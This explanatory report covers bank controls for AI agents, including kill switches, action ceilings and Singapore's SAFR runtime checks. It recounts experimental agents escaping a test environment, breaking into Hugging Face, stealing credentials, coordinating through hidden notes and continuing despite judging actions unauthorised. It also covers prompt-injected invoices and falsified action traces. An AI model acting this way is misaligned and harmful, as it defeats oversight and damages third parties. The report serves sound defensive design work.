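Card-fraud systems and trading algorithms already act alone, but banks have mostly avoided giving that freedom to a language model with an open-ended task.

In a small pilot by DBS and Visa, AI agents bought food and drink for customers with real DBS cards, according to Utkarsh's *DBS partners with Visa to pilot AI driven agentic payments*. The pilot relied on customers' consent. An agent was at T2 if the customer approved each order, and at T3 or T4 if the customer set a budget and let the agent choose. In either case, a wrong purchase costs about the price of a meal, and customers can dispute card payments. The pilot is good evidence that the payment technology works, but it provides little evidence about larger sums.

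Firms outside banking have made it easier for agents to pay. The Asian Banker's *DBS deploys agentic AI in corporate credit, Ant scales FX forecasting* reports that Amazon's cloud business, AWS, has released a payment feature for agents to all its customers. The feature uses digital wallets from the crypto exchange Coinbase and from Privy, a company owned by the payments firm Stripe. A developer can now build an agent that pays for things without asking a bank to design the controls. So not all of finance has held back, although the release does not show how much money agents spend through the feature. This route is less regulated, and crypto payments are usually harder to reverse than card payments. Stripe is more conservative with its own software. Hsu and colleagues cite its report that humans review the more than 1,300 agent-written code changes it merges each week.

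### Why banks hold back

For large payments, the savings from removing a reviewer are tiny compared with the possible loss. Suppose a reviewer costs BNY $60 an hour and spends a minute on each corrected payment, so removing the reviewer saves $1 per payment. Microsoft notes that a misrouted payment can freeze a billion-dollar transfer. At an interest rate of 4%, freezing that transfer for a day costs about $110,000. Removing the reviewer is worthwhile only if the reviewer would have caught fewer than one such error in 110,000 payments. To show that at 95% confidence, BNY would need about 330,000 corrected billion-dollar payments in a row without an error. That would take 132 working days even if BNY's entire $2.5 trillion a day moved in transfers of that size and all of them needed correcting, but only a fraction would.

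The same calculation supports autonomy for small payments. If payments are capped at $5,000 and every error loses the whole amount, a reviewer is worth the cost only if they catch at least one error per 5,000 payments. About 15,000 payments without an error would show that the true error rate is below that. BNY's payments team used to make thousands of manual repairs a day, so it could gather that much evidence within weeks.

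The weak point is the assumption that errors are independent. An agent that misreads one abbreviation as Australia will do so on every payment that contains it. At 30 seconds each, one copy of the agent can process 120 payments an hour, worth up to $600,000 under the per-payment ceiling. An employee working at the old speed would have handled ten or twelve. A ceiling on the total is therefore needed as well.

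An agent can also do damage without making an error in the usual sense. Galletti (2026), in *AI agents don't have to fail in order to cause major problems*, argues that an agent may take an unexpected action in pursuit of its assigned goal, that staff may find this hard to spot at the time, and that the problem can grow as the agent continues. Nimish Panchmatia, the chief data and transformation officer at DBS, gave Computer Weekly the example of an agent that has access to two databases and is told to use only one for a task, but finds that it gets a faster answer by using both. Panchmatia said this had happened elsewhere, though not at DBS. DBS limits the number of steps in a chain of agents, puts checks between the stages, and wants the process to halt whenever an agent deviates. Deloitte also warns that an agent with the wrong permissions may change documents or get stuck in an endless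 loop that is hard to unwind.

Some of the restraint comes from practical limits rather than caution. One executive told Evident that the hardest part of using agents was connecting them to the bank's mainframes, and another said the risk team was already fully occupied with stopping employees from giving AI too much access to client data. A bank with such problems might keep a person in the loop simply because the agent cannot finish the job.

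Letting an agent work without a person is riskier when the bank depends on an outside supplier for its model. PYMNTS reports that, according to Anthropic, the ten largest banks in the Fortune 500 all use Claude. NatWest's assistant runs on OpenAI's models and Starling's on Google's. An outage at any of these suppliers may stop an agent altogether, and the bank may already have reassigned the people who used to do the work. BNY and DBS have built their platforms so that they can switch models. That helps in an outage, but the replacement may make different mistakes, so the bank has to test the agent again.

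Sharing a platform creates a similar problem inside one bank. Hsu and colleagues point out that if the template for agents' logins grants too much access, every agent built from it has the same fault. Herding between banks endangers deposits as well as share prices. Suchitra Nair, who leads Deloitte's regulatory strategy centre for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, told Reuters that herding could make a bank run more likely and faster.

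Insurance may not cover losses from an agent's mistakes. Banks' crime policies are mainly for dishonesty by employees and fraud by outsiders, not for an agent misunderstanding its task. In January 2026, Verisk, which supplies standard policy wording to US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability cover. A bank would not normally claim on general liability cover for a wrong payment, but insurers' interest in these exclusions suggests that they do not yet know how to price the risk.

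Banks also tightened their controls after AI agents escaped from test environments in 2026. Supervision and legal liability remain unsettled, which gives banks further reasons to wait before letting agents act alone. They are even stricter with agents that customers bring from elsewhere. *Why Major Banks Are Reining in Agentic AI* (Daly, 2026) lists five large American banks that restrict or block such agents.

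Ravi Menon, the former head of Singapore's central bank, argued for strict limits on AI agents at an HSBC investment conference in November. He said that a family office, which manages a wealthy family's money, does not approve every trade when it hires an outside manager, and asked, "Why would we grant an AI agent looser boundaries than a seasoned portfolio manager?" (Tan, 2026, *Ex-MAS chief Ravi Menon*).

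Menon's comparison allows more autonomy than it might seem to. A portfolio manager with discretion typically works under a mandate that lists the permitted investments and caps the size of each position, and trades freely within it. An agent on the same terms would be at T4, but those terms may not be tight enough. A manager has a career to lose, makes a limited number of trades in a day, and will probably phone the client if an instruction makes no sense. An agent might make thousands of trades before anyone looks, so it needs limits on speed and total trading that a person's mandate would not normally include. Menon accepted that agents could bring investors significant gains, but warned that they act so quickly and independently that existing safeguards may not contain the risks.

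### The case for moving faster

The potential gains are large. McKinsey's *The future is agentic* predicts that teams of agents will complete credit reviews in near real time instead of days. Lloyds expects AI to raise its productivity by 0.4 to 1.2 percentage points a year for a decade, according to PYMNTS's *Lloyds Banking Group Mobilizes 800 AI Models to Slash Costs* (2026). If those gains compound, the bank would be 4% to 13% more productive after ten years.

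But most of this does not depend on removing the final approval. BNY cut its payment checks from five or six minutes to under 30 seconds with a reviewer still in place, so removing the reviewer could save at most the remaining half-minute. At DBS, the paperwork was slower than the lending decision. Credit memos and related work can take up as much as 40% of a relationship manager's time, and the agents save that time by drafting.

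The argument for autonomy is much stronger in fraud prevention. A thief who gets into an account can send instant payments within seconds, so a reviewer who takes five minutes will be too late to stop them. An agent that can freeze a suspicious payment by itself, but cannot release one, would prevent some of those losses. Its mistakes would be fairly easy to undo, except on very large transfers. A bank should also compare the agent with its actual reviewers, including those who approve everything.

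Waiting also has drawbacks, and DBS's reasoning gives no clear end to the wait. Panchmatia put the pace of innovation in agents' capabilities at "5x" and in their control at "1x", and said that the bank had to close the gap before it allowed autonomy. At those speeds the gap would widen. A workable rule would be to allow autonomy for a particular task, such as repairing payments below $5,000, once the controls are good enough for that task, even if they are far from good enough for the most capable agent on the market.

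A bank can collect evidence on whether to remove human approval while keeping that approval in place. It can record what the agent would have done at each approval, hide the agent's answer from the reviewer, and compare the two afterwards. Reviews take longer when the reviewer has to work out the answer independently, so a bank might do this for only one payment in twenty. It would learn how often the agent and the reviewer are each wrong, and could begin by removing approval from the smallest payments.

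## The 2026 agent escapes and the controls banks added

In July 2026, experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The agents had pursued an ordinary goal, a good test result, by means that nobody had authorised. No bank was breached, but several US banks set up teams to find out whether their own agents could behave the same way.

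### What happened at OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It used fewer safeguards than its products have and tried to keep the models off the internet. According to the company's fuller account from August, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got around the restrictions and searched other companies' systems for the test answers.

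In late May, an OpenAI team noticed an agent reaching the internet without permission, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know the extent of the behaviour. OpenAI had rebuilt the affected system by 8 July, but agents regained internet access that day. They broke into Hugging Face's servers on 11 July and extended their access the next day. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI's security alert came only on 19 July, the day the agents also gained administrator access to one of its research clusters. The company connected the two events on 20 July and announced its involvement on 21 July.

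The agents gained access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials (passwords and digital keys), according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company found no tampering with the public models it hosts. It rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the credentials and reported the incident to law enforcement. The agents also copied some private test data into a public dataset and took control of a customer's application on Modal, a cloud platform. In a July update to its initial report, OpenAI (2026) said they had also got into four accounts on four other services. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data. It locked away the research model mainly responsible and paused part of the training of its newest models. At the end of August, its largest planned training run was still on hold.

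A bank's agent would be safer to begin with, since nobody would ask it to hack anything or remove its safeguards. OpenAI later found that the models' tendency to attack surrounding systems could drop more than a hundredfold under ChatGPT's normal instructions and controls. The remaining rate matters more to a bank than the size of the reduction. If an agent misbehaved in one run in ten without the controls, a hundredfold reduction would still leave one run in a thousand, or two a month for a manufacturer with 2,000 monthly invoices. The real rate for invoices should be far lower, because paying them gives an agent much less reason to attack anything, but a bank would have to measure it.

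The incident also undermines the common assumption in such measurements that agents fail independently, so a bank that runs a hundred copies of an agent can't rely on that assumption. OpenAI intended many of the agents to work separately, but they found ways to leave each other messages, and then shared discoveries and divided up the work.

### What US banks changed

Several large and mid-sized US banks have since tightened controls on agents they built themselves, according to Reuters' *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (23 November 2026). They were already blocking outside agents from customers' accounts. Reuters relied on unnamed sources, with only one or two for most of the specific measures, so some measures may be in use at just a few banks.

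The incident was only one reason for the changes. The Daily Record (2026) reported in June, before the break-in, that federal examiners had begun asking banks about kill switches and contingency plans. Banks already had some of the access controls and have since tested, strengthened or extended them, according to The News International's *S banks go on the defensive for tighter controls against AI agents* (2026), a summary of the Reuters report.

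One source told Reuters that banks now limit how long an agent can keep working. A time limit helps against damage that builds up slowly, as in the Hugging Face break-in, which took days and in which the agents mainly responsible used an enormous amount of computation. It does little against fast damage. Knight Capital lost $460 million in 45 minutes, so a one-hour limit would not have prevented that loss. If the manufacturer's supplier agent had a $50,000 ceiling on each payment but none on the daily total, it could send $6 million in an hour by making a payment every 30 seconds.

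A time limit also fails if the next run continues where the last one stopped. Some of OpenAI's agents left notes for themselves that other agents then found and used. The supplier agent needs to remember on Thursday what it asked a supplier on Tuesday, so rather than delete its notes after each run, a bank would do better to keep them where staff can inspect them and other agents cannot write to them.

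The same source said that banks are keeping passwords out of agents' reach. For example, a separate program can hold the password and log in for the agent, so that the agent never sees it. This limits the damage to what the agent's own access allows, so an agent without the treasurer's password can't approve a payment as the treasurer. The News International reports that banks are also studying how to detect an agent that uses an employee's credentials. None of this prevents an agent from misusing the access it is supposed to have. The supplier agent could still pay a fraudster who sends it a convincing invoice.

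Banks are also putting activity records beyond agents' reach, so that agents cannot alter the evidence of what they did. Good records can help a bank stop a loss sooner and work out what to reverse, though they don't prevent the loss. Hugging Face reconstructed the intrusion into its systems in hours from a log of more than 17,000 events. But a log is useful only if somebody reads and understands it. Knight's staff had 97 emails about their faulty router before the market opened, and OpenAI had seen signs of trouble in late May.

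Four sources said that banks are limiting what their agents can reach, for example by separating them from critical systems. If an agent that drafts credit memos goes wrong, separation stops the problem from spreading to payments. Separation is much less useful for the supplier agent, which needs a connection to the payment system to do its job, so banks have to limit what the agent can do through that connection. Separation can also fail, as it did at OpenAI, which had described its test environment as "highly isolated".

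Two sources said that banks keep test environments separate from their everyday systems. An untested agent's mistakes then affect dummy accounts rather than customers. But the agent may behave differently in real use, where fraudsters write to it and other systems are slow or out of date. Isolating a test more usually makes it less realistic. A bank can partly make up for this by releasing the agent gradually, with low limits on its activity, much as EU rules require for trading algorithms.

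Tests need monitoring too. OpenAI already had software that checked many of its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but did not run it on these tests. The company later found that the current version of the software would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. *Barclays built a system to spot AI agents that might go rogue* (Mannix, 2026) describes a similar research system at the bank, which flags agents about to do something risky. Such a system is most useful if it can also hold up the action, which Knight's position limit could not do.

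Finally, one source said that banks are planning how to keep operating if they have to shut an agent down. These plans limit the harm a shutdown does, which makes staff more willing to order one. According to The News International, banks are testing backups for loan processing, fraud detection and financial-crime reviews. A backup is more urgent for fraud detection than for loan processing, because fraud continues while the agent is off, whereas loan applicants can usually wait a day. Regulators in the United States and Europe are also looking at how well banks could recover from serious disruptions, according to *Banks Are Embracing AI* (Ofonagoro, 2026).

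Staffing may be the hardest part of such a plan. If an agent did a whole job at the speed of BNY's assisted payment checks, a bank would need ten to twelve trained people to replace one copy of it, and it might no longer employ them.

Banks are also reviewing kill switches that would disconnect a faulty agent and identify any processes it had started, since these might keep running after the agent stops. A kill switch needs a rule for when to use it. OpenAI now expects staff who receive one of its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This default is sensible because nobody has to prove that something is wrong before stopping it. But 30 minutes is much too long for payments, because the supplier agent could send $3 million in that time at $50,000 every 30 seconds. A manufacturer willing to lose $100,000 could allow only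 one minute, which is too short for a person to investigate, so the software would have to pause the agent before anyone investigated.

### JPMorgan Chase's eight practices

JPMorgan Chase described a broader set of controls in July, in its response to a consultation by the Financial Stability Board (FSB). The FSB had proposed 12 practices on 10 June for financial firms that use any kind of AI. Four deal with firm-wide governance, including the role of the board of directors. Six deal with individual uses of AI, covering risk assessment, model choice, data, explainability, performance and human oversight. The other two cover cyber risk and outside suppliers. The FSB published the final version in October 2026.

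The practices are not binding. The FSB calls them a "menu" and expects large, complex firms to do more than small ones. In its press release, the FSB (2026) said it had not developed them to address recent risks from the most capable models, although some would help. In one of the consultation's case studies, a fraud-detection agent proposes new rules, and the bank's analysts must approve each one before it takes effect. This is roughly T2, with a person still approving every material action.

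In its response, JPMorgan Chase advised firms against framing agents as "synthetic employees", but banks still give each agent its own credentials and permissions, as they do with staff. It is dangerous to give an agent the same access as a person in the same job, because banks often give employees more access than they need, on the basis that employees can use judgement and have jobs to lose.

JPMorgan Chase's *Response to Consultation* went in on 22 July, the day after OpenAI announced its involvement in the Hugging Face incident, so the incident probably had little influence on it. The bank recommends eight practices, each to the extent that an agent's risks justify it:

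| Practice | What a bank would do |
|---|---|
| Attribution and traceability | Record which actions an agent took, and who started, approved or supervised it |
| Containment | Limit the systems, data and other agents it can interact with |
| Identity, delegated authority and least privilege | Give it only the access it needs, with a clear owner |
| Zero trust and runtime enforcement | Check proposed actions against its authority before they take effect |
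| Escalation boundaries | Define when it must stop, ask for confirmation or hand over to a person |
| Evaluation and continuous assurance | Test the whole workflow before launch and keep monitoring it afterwards |
| Circuit breakers, resiliency and human override | Be able to halt or restrict it, and plan for how it fails |
| Named human accountability | Make an identifiable person answerable for the agent and its controls |

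Least privilege means giving an agent the narrowest access that still lets it do its job. JPMorgan Chase wants access to depend on the circumstances of an action as well as on the agent's identity. For the supplier agent, the bank could allow a payment only if the supplier is on the approved list, the warehouse has logged the delivery and nobody has already paid the invoice. The agent would also need its own login, because with the treasurer's login it could do everything the treasurer can. Combining harmless permissions can also create risk. For example, an agent that can read the company's price agreements and write to suppliers could tell one supplier what another charges.

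An escalation boundary sets out when the agent must stop or ask a person. JPMorgan Chase suggests considering an action's consequences, reversibility, sensitivity and effect on outsiders. Some actions would be forbidden, while others would need approval from one or two people. Suppose a regular supplier sends an invoice for $45,000 and offers a discount for payment today, but the warehouse has not logged the goods. The $50,000 ceiling alone would let the payment through. An escalation boundary would require the agent to ask the treasurer, who could call the warehouse.

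Ordinary software should apply that boundary, because the agent may not. One of OpenAI's agents wrote in its reasoning that its actions were "arguably unauthorized", but carried on. Another paused over similar doubts, then went ahead after a fellow agent wrote "GO". JPMorgan Chase's zero-trust practice covers the second case, since it advises against automatically trusting other agents. A fraudster could also deceive the supplier agent so thoroughly that it had no doubts and never asked, but a simple program could still detect that the delivery record was missing.

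A bank also has to keep the number of escalations manageable. If 5% of the manufacturer's 2,000 monthly invoices go to the treasurer and each takes ten minutes, that is about 17 hours of work a month. At 30% it is 100 hours, and the treasurer will probably start approving them without reading them. JPMorgan Chase recommends reviewing patterns of approvals, changes and overrides to catch this.

Controlled failure means an agent stops safely when it cannot finish its work. If the warehouse system goes down and the supplier agent can no longer check deliveries, it might try to finish the job another way, such as by emailing suppliers to ask whether they delivered the goods, and a dishonest supplier would say yes. An agent with a controlled failure mode would hold the invoices it could not check, pay the rest and alert the treasurer. Even if it held a full day's $400,000 of payments and lost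 a 2% discount on all of them, the cost would be $8,000.

The hacking test in the OpenAI incident had 898 tasks, including 198 that OpenAI's models had never solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. The agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that seemed impossible. OpenAI is now training its models to stop safely or ask for clarification when they cannot complete a task. That should help, but a bank would still need to block payments that depend on a missing record, in case the training fails.

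JPMorgan Chase says that it is building the framework now to support "more advanced agentic AI capabilities in the future", and that many of the practices are "nascent" and not yet in uniform use across the industry. Its letter therefore shows what one large bank thinks it will need, but is weak evidence that any particular control works. Some of the controls also depend on vendors. A bank that buys an agent may not be able to see enough of how it works to test it properly, so JPMorgan Chase wants policymakers to expect minimum controls and more openness from vendors.

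The bank also asks the Board not to require the same controls for every agent. It has an interest in flexible rules, but the argument is reasonable. An agent that only summarises research doesn't need two people to approve its work. But a bank could avoid an expensive control by rating an agent as low risk. The Board could keep the flexibility for most agents but require a few controls, such as a tested way to stop the agent, for any agent that can send money outside the bank without approval.

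Banks' controls should include an action ceiling, such as a cap on how much money an agent can move in a day. None of JPMorgan Chase's eight practices is specifically a cap of this kind. A bank could include one under containment or runtime enforcement, but listing it separately would be sensible after Knight's losses. The News International reports that some US banks are moving in this direction by limiting how much work an agent can do.

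### The survey on kill switches

Many banks may still have trouble stopping an agent, but the best-known figure on this is misleading. It comes from American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting*, an article about a survey of 230 US banking professionals in the first half of 2026. Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance software to banks, asked respondents which area of AI risk their bank was least prepared for. Kill-switch protocols were chosen by 34%, and reporting AI failures to regulators by 38%. The headline adds the two figures.

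Neither answer means that the bank lacks the control. The 34% could include banks with a good kill switch but even better controls elsewhere, and could leave out banks with no kill switch if the respondent thought their failure reporting was even worse. The true share of banks without kill switches could therefore be well below or well above 34%. The respondents were individual bankers, some of whom may work for the same bank, and Wolters Kluwer asked them about AI models in general rather than agents. The survey does show that bankers worry most about these two areas, which is a reason for concern but a much weaker finding than the headline.

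A more useful survey would cover when each bank last stopped one of its agents as a test, how long that took and whether the work continued. Sumeet Chabria, a consultant and former technology executive at Bank of America, told American Banker that a kill switch nobody has tested in production "isn't a control". He wants banks to rehearse who has the authority to use it, what triggers it, what the fallback is, and who informs the regulator and customers.

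Sultan Meghji, a former chief innovation officer at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, warned that suddenly switching off an AI system in the middle of payments or fraud checks could itself cause an incident. He recommended slowing the system first, then restricting it, then requiring human approval, and finally stopping it. For the supplier agent, a bank might cut the payment ceiling from $50,000 to $5,000 at the first sign of trouble and have the treasurer approve every payment if the problem continued. A fast fault like Knight's would leave no time for these steps, so the bank should stop the agent immediately.

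Meghji is more worried about errors that nobody notices. The bankers in the survey thought agents without enough human control were most dangerous in lending (33%) and debt collection (30%), where an agent could make slightly wrong decisions for months. A kill switch doesn't help until someone finds the problem, so the bank has to look for it. Suppose an agent makes 3,000 decisions a day and its error rate rises from 0.2% to 1%. If staff check 50 decisions at random each day, they will find about 15 errors in a month, up from the usual three. The bank could then stop the agent after about 900 wrong decisions instead of the nearly 11,000 it would make in a year.

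## Singapore's proposal to check each action before it happens

One of JPMorgan Chase's eight practices was a runtime check, which tests each proposed action against the agent's authority and the firm's rules before the action takes effect. One of the most detailed public designs for such a check comes from the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, which published a white paper called *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR) on 3 July 2026. According to PYMNTS's *Your Bank’s AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip*, eight companies helped develop it: Ant International, Circle, HSBC, JPMorgan Chase, Manulife, Mastercard, OCBC and Visa.

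SAFR is currently voluntary. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) points out that it is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation, and that it does not anticipate what future guidance will require. MAS does not run a SAFR service, so each bank has to build or buy the parts. Charltons Quantum's consultancy note *Singapore* still advises firms to assume that inspectors will ask about SAFR. It makes this reasonable guess because MAS's earlier AI frameworks also began as voluntary work with industry and later shaped its supervision.

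The white paper, as quoted in *SAFR Assumes You Have Treblle* (Boksic, 2026), starts from gaps in banks' existing controls. Model risk management tests an agent before launch and auditors examine it afterwards, but nobody checks a payment when the agent makes it. When an agent refers something to a person, it often just sends an email or flags it on a dashboard, with no deadline and no record for auditors. Each institution has also built its own guardrails, which do not work with those of other institutions.

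### One payment through the four parts

Suppose the manufacturer is in Singapore, and its bank runs the supplier agent under SAFR with a limit of S$50,000 per payment. A packaging company emails an invoice for S$38,000. The agent matches it to an order, finds the delivery record and decides to pay.

The agent cannot send the payment itself. Instead, it submits a "governance envelope", a structured record of what it intends to do, why, and on what evidence. The envelope gives the type and details of the action, here a payment of S$38,000 to a particular account. It also contains an "action trace", which lists the tools the agent used, the data it retrieved and the checks it made.

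Software then checks the agent's identity against its entry in a register before checking anything else. Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* explains that this step ties each proposed action to a recognised agent. If the supplier agent and the payroll agent shared a login, the bank couldn't tell which agent had proposed the action and might apply the wrong limits.

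The next part, the controls repository, is the bank's rulebook in a form that software can apply. It combines the bank's own policies, legal requirements, product rules and the customer's instructions. For this payment, the relevant rules might be the S$50,000 ceiling, the list of approved suppliers and the requirement for a delivery record. Boksic distinguishes ordinary controls from controls specific to AI. Ordinary controls, such as authorisation checks and exposure limits, always give the same answer for the same inputs. Controls specific to AI, such as a judgement of whether the evidence is good enough, often produce a probability rather than a yes or no.

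The disposition engine applies these rules and assigns one of four outcomes. Under "auto-execute", the payment goes ahead. Under "observe", it also goes ahead, but the system flags it for review. "Escalate" holds it until a person decides, and "deny" blocks it. The bank sets its own thresholds, so the outcomes below are only illustrative:

| Proposed payment | Outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| S$38,000 to an approved supplier, delivery logged | Auto-execute | It meets every rule |
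| S$400 to a regular courier, slightly above its usual bill | Observe | A mistake would be cheap, so review can wait |
| S$38,000 to an approved supplier whose bank details changed yesterday | Escalate | The change is unusual and the money may be hard to recover |
| S$62,000 to an approved supplier | Deny | It exceeds the ceiling |

Five factors help to determine the outcome: reversibility, the amount of money, the severity of the effect on customers, regulatory sensitivity, and how unusual the action is. It would be safer for a bank to let the worst score set the minimum level of review than to average the five, because averaging could let a very large, irreversible payment pass if it was routine in every other respect. "Observe" makes little sense for large payments, since a reviewer who finds a mistake the next morning may be too late to get the money back.

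Finally, the audit log records the envelope, the agent's mandate, the rules applied, the outcome and the reason for it, and the time each stage took. The log is append-only (software can add entries but not change or delete them) and tamper-evident (any alteration can be detected). A common way to make a log tamper-evident is to store with each entry a short code computed from the previous entry. If someone later edits an entry, the codes after it no longer match. Someone who controls the whole log could recompute every code, so the bank should regularly give the latest code to an outsider, such as its auditor.

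The supplier agent's autonomy tier depends on the payment. It is at T4 for payments that go through automatically and closer to T2 for escalated ones. A bank could therefore raise an agent's autonomy gradually by moving one type of payment at a time from "escalate" to "auto-execute".

### Keeping information separate from authority

Suppose the packaging company's email also says, "Our bank details have changed, and your treasurer has approved the new account." The agent has to read emails to do its job, and language models cannot reliably distinguish their operator's instructions from text a stranger has written to look like instructions. A safe design therefore lets the email influence the agent's proposals but never its permissions. The approved-supplier list would determine the account, and only the treasurer could change it, through a separate login.

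BIAN's *Agent Governance Protocol*, a parallel design from a banking standards body, applies this principle. An authorised controller issues the agent a signed "capability token" for specified actions, which the controller can revoke. No action goes ahead without a valid token, wherever the instruction came from. A fraudster who convinces the agent still has no token for the new account. BIAN lists more than 200 tests of whether software conforms to the protocol. Passing them would show that a bank had built the system as specified, but would not measure how often a determined attacker could get money out.

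SAFR has a related weakness, which its white paper acknowledges. The agent writes its own action trace, and a sophisticated attacker could plant text that makes the agent submit a false but consistent trace. For example, the agent might state in the envelope that it had checked the warehouse's records when it had only read an email about them. Boksic suggests comparing the trace with an independent record of the requests the agent sent. Boksic's company, Treblle, sells software that makes such records, but the suggestion is sound because the comparison would expose a check that never took place.

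It would not help if the agent consulted the warehouse but misread the answer. For the facts that matter most, the checkpoint should look up the record itself, so that it rejects a payment with no recorded delivery, whatever the agent wrote in the envelope. This takes more work, because the bank has to connect the checkpoint to the manufacturer's warehouse, ledger and supplier list. Someone could still falsify the warehouse record, but deceiving the agent alone would no longer be enough to get the payment through.

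### What the industry trials covered

Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance* (2026) gives MAS's account of the three areas in which the companies have tried SAFR. In payments and treasury operations, agents can carry out routine transactions within mandates set in advance. In wealth management, agents review documents and write structured assessments to speed up compliance work. In client engagement, agents produce insights about clients and draft material for staff to use.

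Xinhua's *Singapore unveils safeguards framework for AI agents in finance* (2026) describes this as testing, while the law firms say that members "applied" the framework. Neither Xinhua's report nor the law firms' summaries give any results, such as the number of payments, the error rate, or how many bad actions the checkpoint stopped. MAS associates the uses with better efficiency and faster, more consistent review, but gives no figures. Only the payments work directly concerns agents that move money. A draft or an assessment can do harm, but a person normally reads it before anything happens, so success in the other two areas would be weak evidence that SAFR can contain a highly autonomous agent.

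A useful trial would report what share of proposed payments fell under each of the four outcomes, and how many of the automatic ones later proved wrong. It would also include simulated attacks, such as a thousand false invoices, some of which break no written rule, and report how many the checkpoint let through. More pilots may provide such figures, since a new body, the Future of Finance Institute, is to support industry trials of SAFR. Commercial versions are at a similar stage. PYMNTS reports that in May the payments company Fiserv launched a system for running and controlling banks' agents. Six banks helped build it, and two institutions were using a test version by August.

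### Why a limit on each payment is not enough

A check on each action can approve every payment in a series that is disastrous as a whole. In the earlier example, a supplier agent pays S$50,000 every 30 seconds with no limit on the total. If a fault sent every payment to the wrong account, the loss would reach S$10 million after 200 payments, in an hour and 40 minutes. With a daily limit of S$500,000, the checkpoint would deny the eleventh payment, five minutes after the fault began.

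| Limits | Wrong payments that day | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| S$50,000 per payment, no total | 200 | S$10 million |
| S$50,000 per payment, S$500,000 a day | 10 | S$500,000 |

Genuine payments also count towards the total, so if the agent had already paid S$380,000 of real invoices that morning, the ceiling would allow only two wrong payments. But the total resets each day, so an unnoticed fault could still cost the bank S$10 million over 20 working days, although suppliers would probably complain about unpaid invoices long before then. The daily ceiling gives the bank weeks rather than minutes to find the problem, and a weekly or monthly ceiling would limit the loss further.

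The ceiling works better as a rolling 24-hour total than as a daily total that resets at midnight, which would allow S$500,000 in the five minutes before the reset and another S$500,000 in the five minutes after. It should apply to the manufacturer's account rather than to each agent, because ten copies with separate limits could pay out S$5 million a day.

The checkpoint must also handle payments that arrive together. Suppose the agent has spent S$450,000 and submits twenty payments of S$50,000 at once. If the checkpoint adds each payment separately to the same S$450,000, all twenty pass and the total reaches S$1.45 million. To prevent this, the checkpoint has to reserve the money for each payment when approving it, before checking the next, and release the money if the payment fails. Knight made a version of this mistake in 2012, when some of its position limits did not count orders it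 had sent that were still unfilled.

### Confidence thresholds and action ceilings

A bank can also control the agent with a confidence threshold. The agent, or a second model that checks its work, estimates the probability that a payment is correct, and the payment goes through automatically only if the estimate reaches a set level, such as 99%. Some of SAFR's AI-specific controls could work like this. A threshold can reduce the number of mistakes, whereas a ceiling limits what they can cost, so a bank can't use one in place of the other.

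Even if the estimates were perfectly accurate, a 99% threshold alone would allow up to 20 wrong payments among 2,000 a month, and any one of them could empty the account. If there were only a ceiling, an error-prone agent could lose up to that amount every day.

The right threshold also depends on the amount, just as removing a reviewer makes more sense for BNY's small payments than for its large ones. If a review costs S$10 and catches every mistake, and a wrong payment is lost entirely, 99% confidence is enough to skip the review only for payments up to S$1,000. For a S$50,000 payment, the agent would need to be 99.98% confident. A bank would need about 15,000 payments without an error, or more than seven months of the manufacturer's invoices, to show that such an estimate was reliable, so it will rarely have enough evidence to rely on the threshold for large payments.

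Fraud makes the agent's confidence estimate even less reliable. A criminal's invoice may match the order perfectly, while a real supplier's invoice has a missing reference number and a misplaced credit note. The agent might then be more confident about the fraudulent invoice. Ordinary errors would affect payments more or less at random, but a fraudster can keep adjusting an invoice until it passes. The bank should therefore let low confidence move a payment from "auto-execute" to "escalate", but never let high confidence raise a ceiling.

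### Harmful actions that break no rule

A runtime check can stop only what its rules cover. The supplier agent might order and pay for twice as much packaging as the factory needs, from an approved supplier, with every delivery logged. Each payment would look correct because the mistake is in the plan. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) argues that failure is a normal part of agentic systems, because an agent can go wrong when it turns a goal into a plan and when it carries out that plan. An agent may also cut corners to finish a task, and the more smoothly it works, the harder this is to notice.

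One reply is to narrow the agent's authority by listing what it may do, rather than what it may not, so that anything nobody thought about is unavailable by default. This works well for restricting kinds of action. An agent with permission only to pay existing invoices, for example, could not order the extra packaging. It works less well when an action is normally acceptable but the rules don't account for the circumstances. If the treasurer heard on the phone this morning that a supplier was about to go bankrupt, a prepayment to that supplier would still satisfy every rule in the repository. The *Microsoft Agent Governance Toolkit* documentation reports that no policy violation got past the toolkit's checks in benchmarks, but such benchmarks can count only violations of written policies.

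SAFR's factor for unusual actions may catch some of the rest. A sudden tripling of packaging orders would stand out against a year of ordinary ones. But a new agent has no history, and an agent that has behaved badly from the start will make bad behaviour look normal. If an agent spends money, the bank should start it with minimal permissions, perhaps ten suppliers and S$1,000 per payment, and add to them as the bank learns. *DIR Governance*, a set of project notes on controlling agents, rightly says that nobody can write a complete rulebook in advance, but it suggests starting with minimal governance, watching what the agent does and then refining its limits.

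The same notes give an example of how many small actions can add up to harm. An agent that may offer discounts of up to 15% can offer 14.9% to every customer. Each discount is within the limit, but over hundreds of sales they could eliminate the business's profit. A limit on the average discount over a month would prevent this, and the same method works for payments.

Suppose the manufacturer accepts invoices within 1% of the order value, to avoid arguing over small differences. That is S$40 on an average invoice of S$4,000. If the agent always accepts the top of the range, the manufacturer overpays by S$80,000 a month on 2,000 invoices, but no single payment looks suspicious. Honest differences go in both directions and mostly cancel out. If they were spread evenly across the range, their monthly sum would usually be within about S$2,000 of zero. An average overpayment of only S$5 an invoice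 would bring the sum to S$10,000. A running total can therefore reveal a pattern that a reviewer checking one invoice at a time would almost certainly miss.

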